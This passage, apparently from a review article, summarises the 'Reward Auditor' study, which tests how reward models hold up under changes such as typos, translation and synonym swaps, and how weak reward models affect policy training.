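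*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models more broadly by making changes that shouldn't affect which of two responses is better. Some add typing errors or an irrelevant web link to the prompt, while others translate the responses, replace words with synonyms or alter the formatting. The audit uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the model's confidence in the better response before and after each change, then tests whether the average drop is larger than chance would produce.

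The team audited 26 reward models with ten such changes, and 21 of the models failed to hold up under both prompt and response changes. On chat questions, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models. Translation and synonyms can subtly change a response's meaning, so some of these drops may be justified.

To see whether these weaknesses affect training, Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low audit risk and five with high risk. They trained two policies with each, one on clean data and one on data with similar changes, and used GPT-5 to compare the two. The policy trained on altered data tended to do worse against its clean-data counterpart when the reward model had higher risk, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from both ends of the scale probably strengthened the correlation. The comparison measures how much the changes harm training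 with a given reward model, so it doesn't show which reward model produces the best policy.

In the audit, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had no significant weakness on chat questions, while Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had six. Yet in Frick and colleagues' experiment, training with the OffsetBias model produced the better policy.
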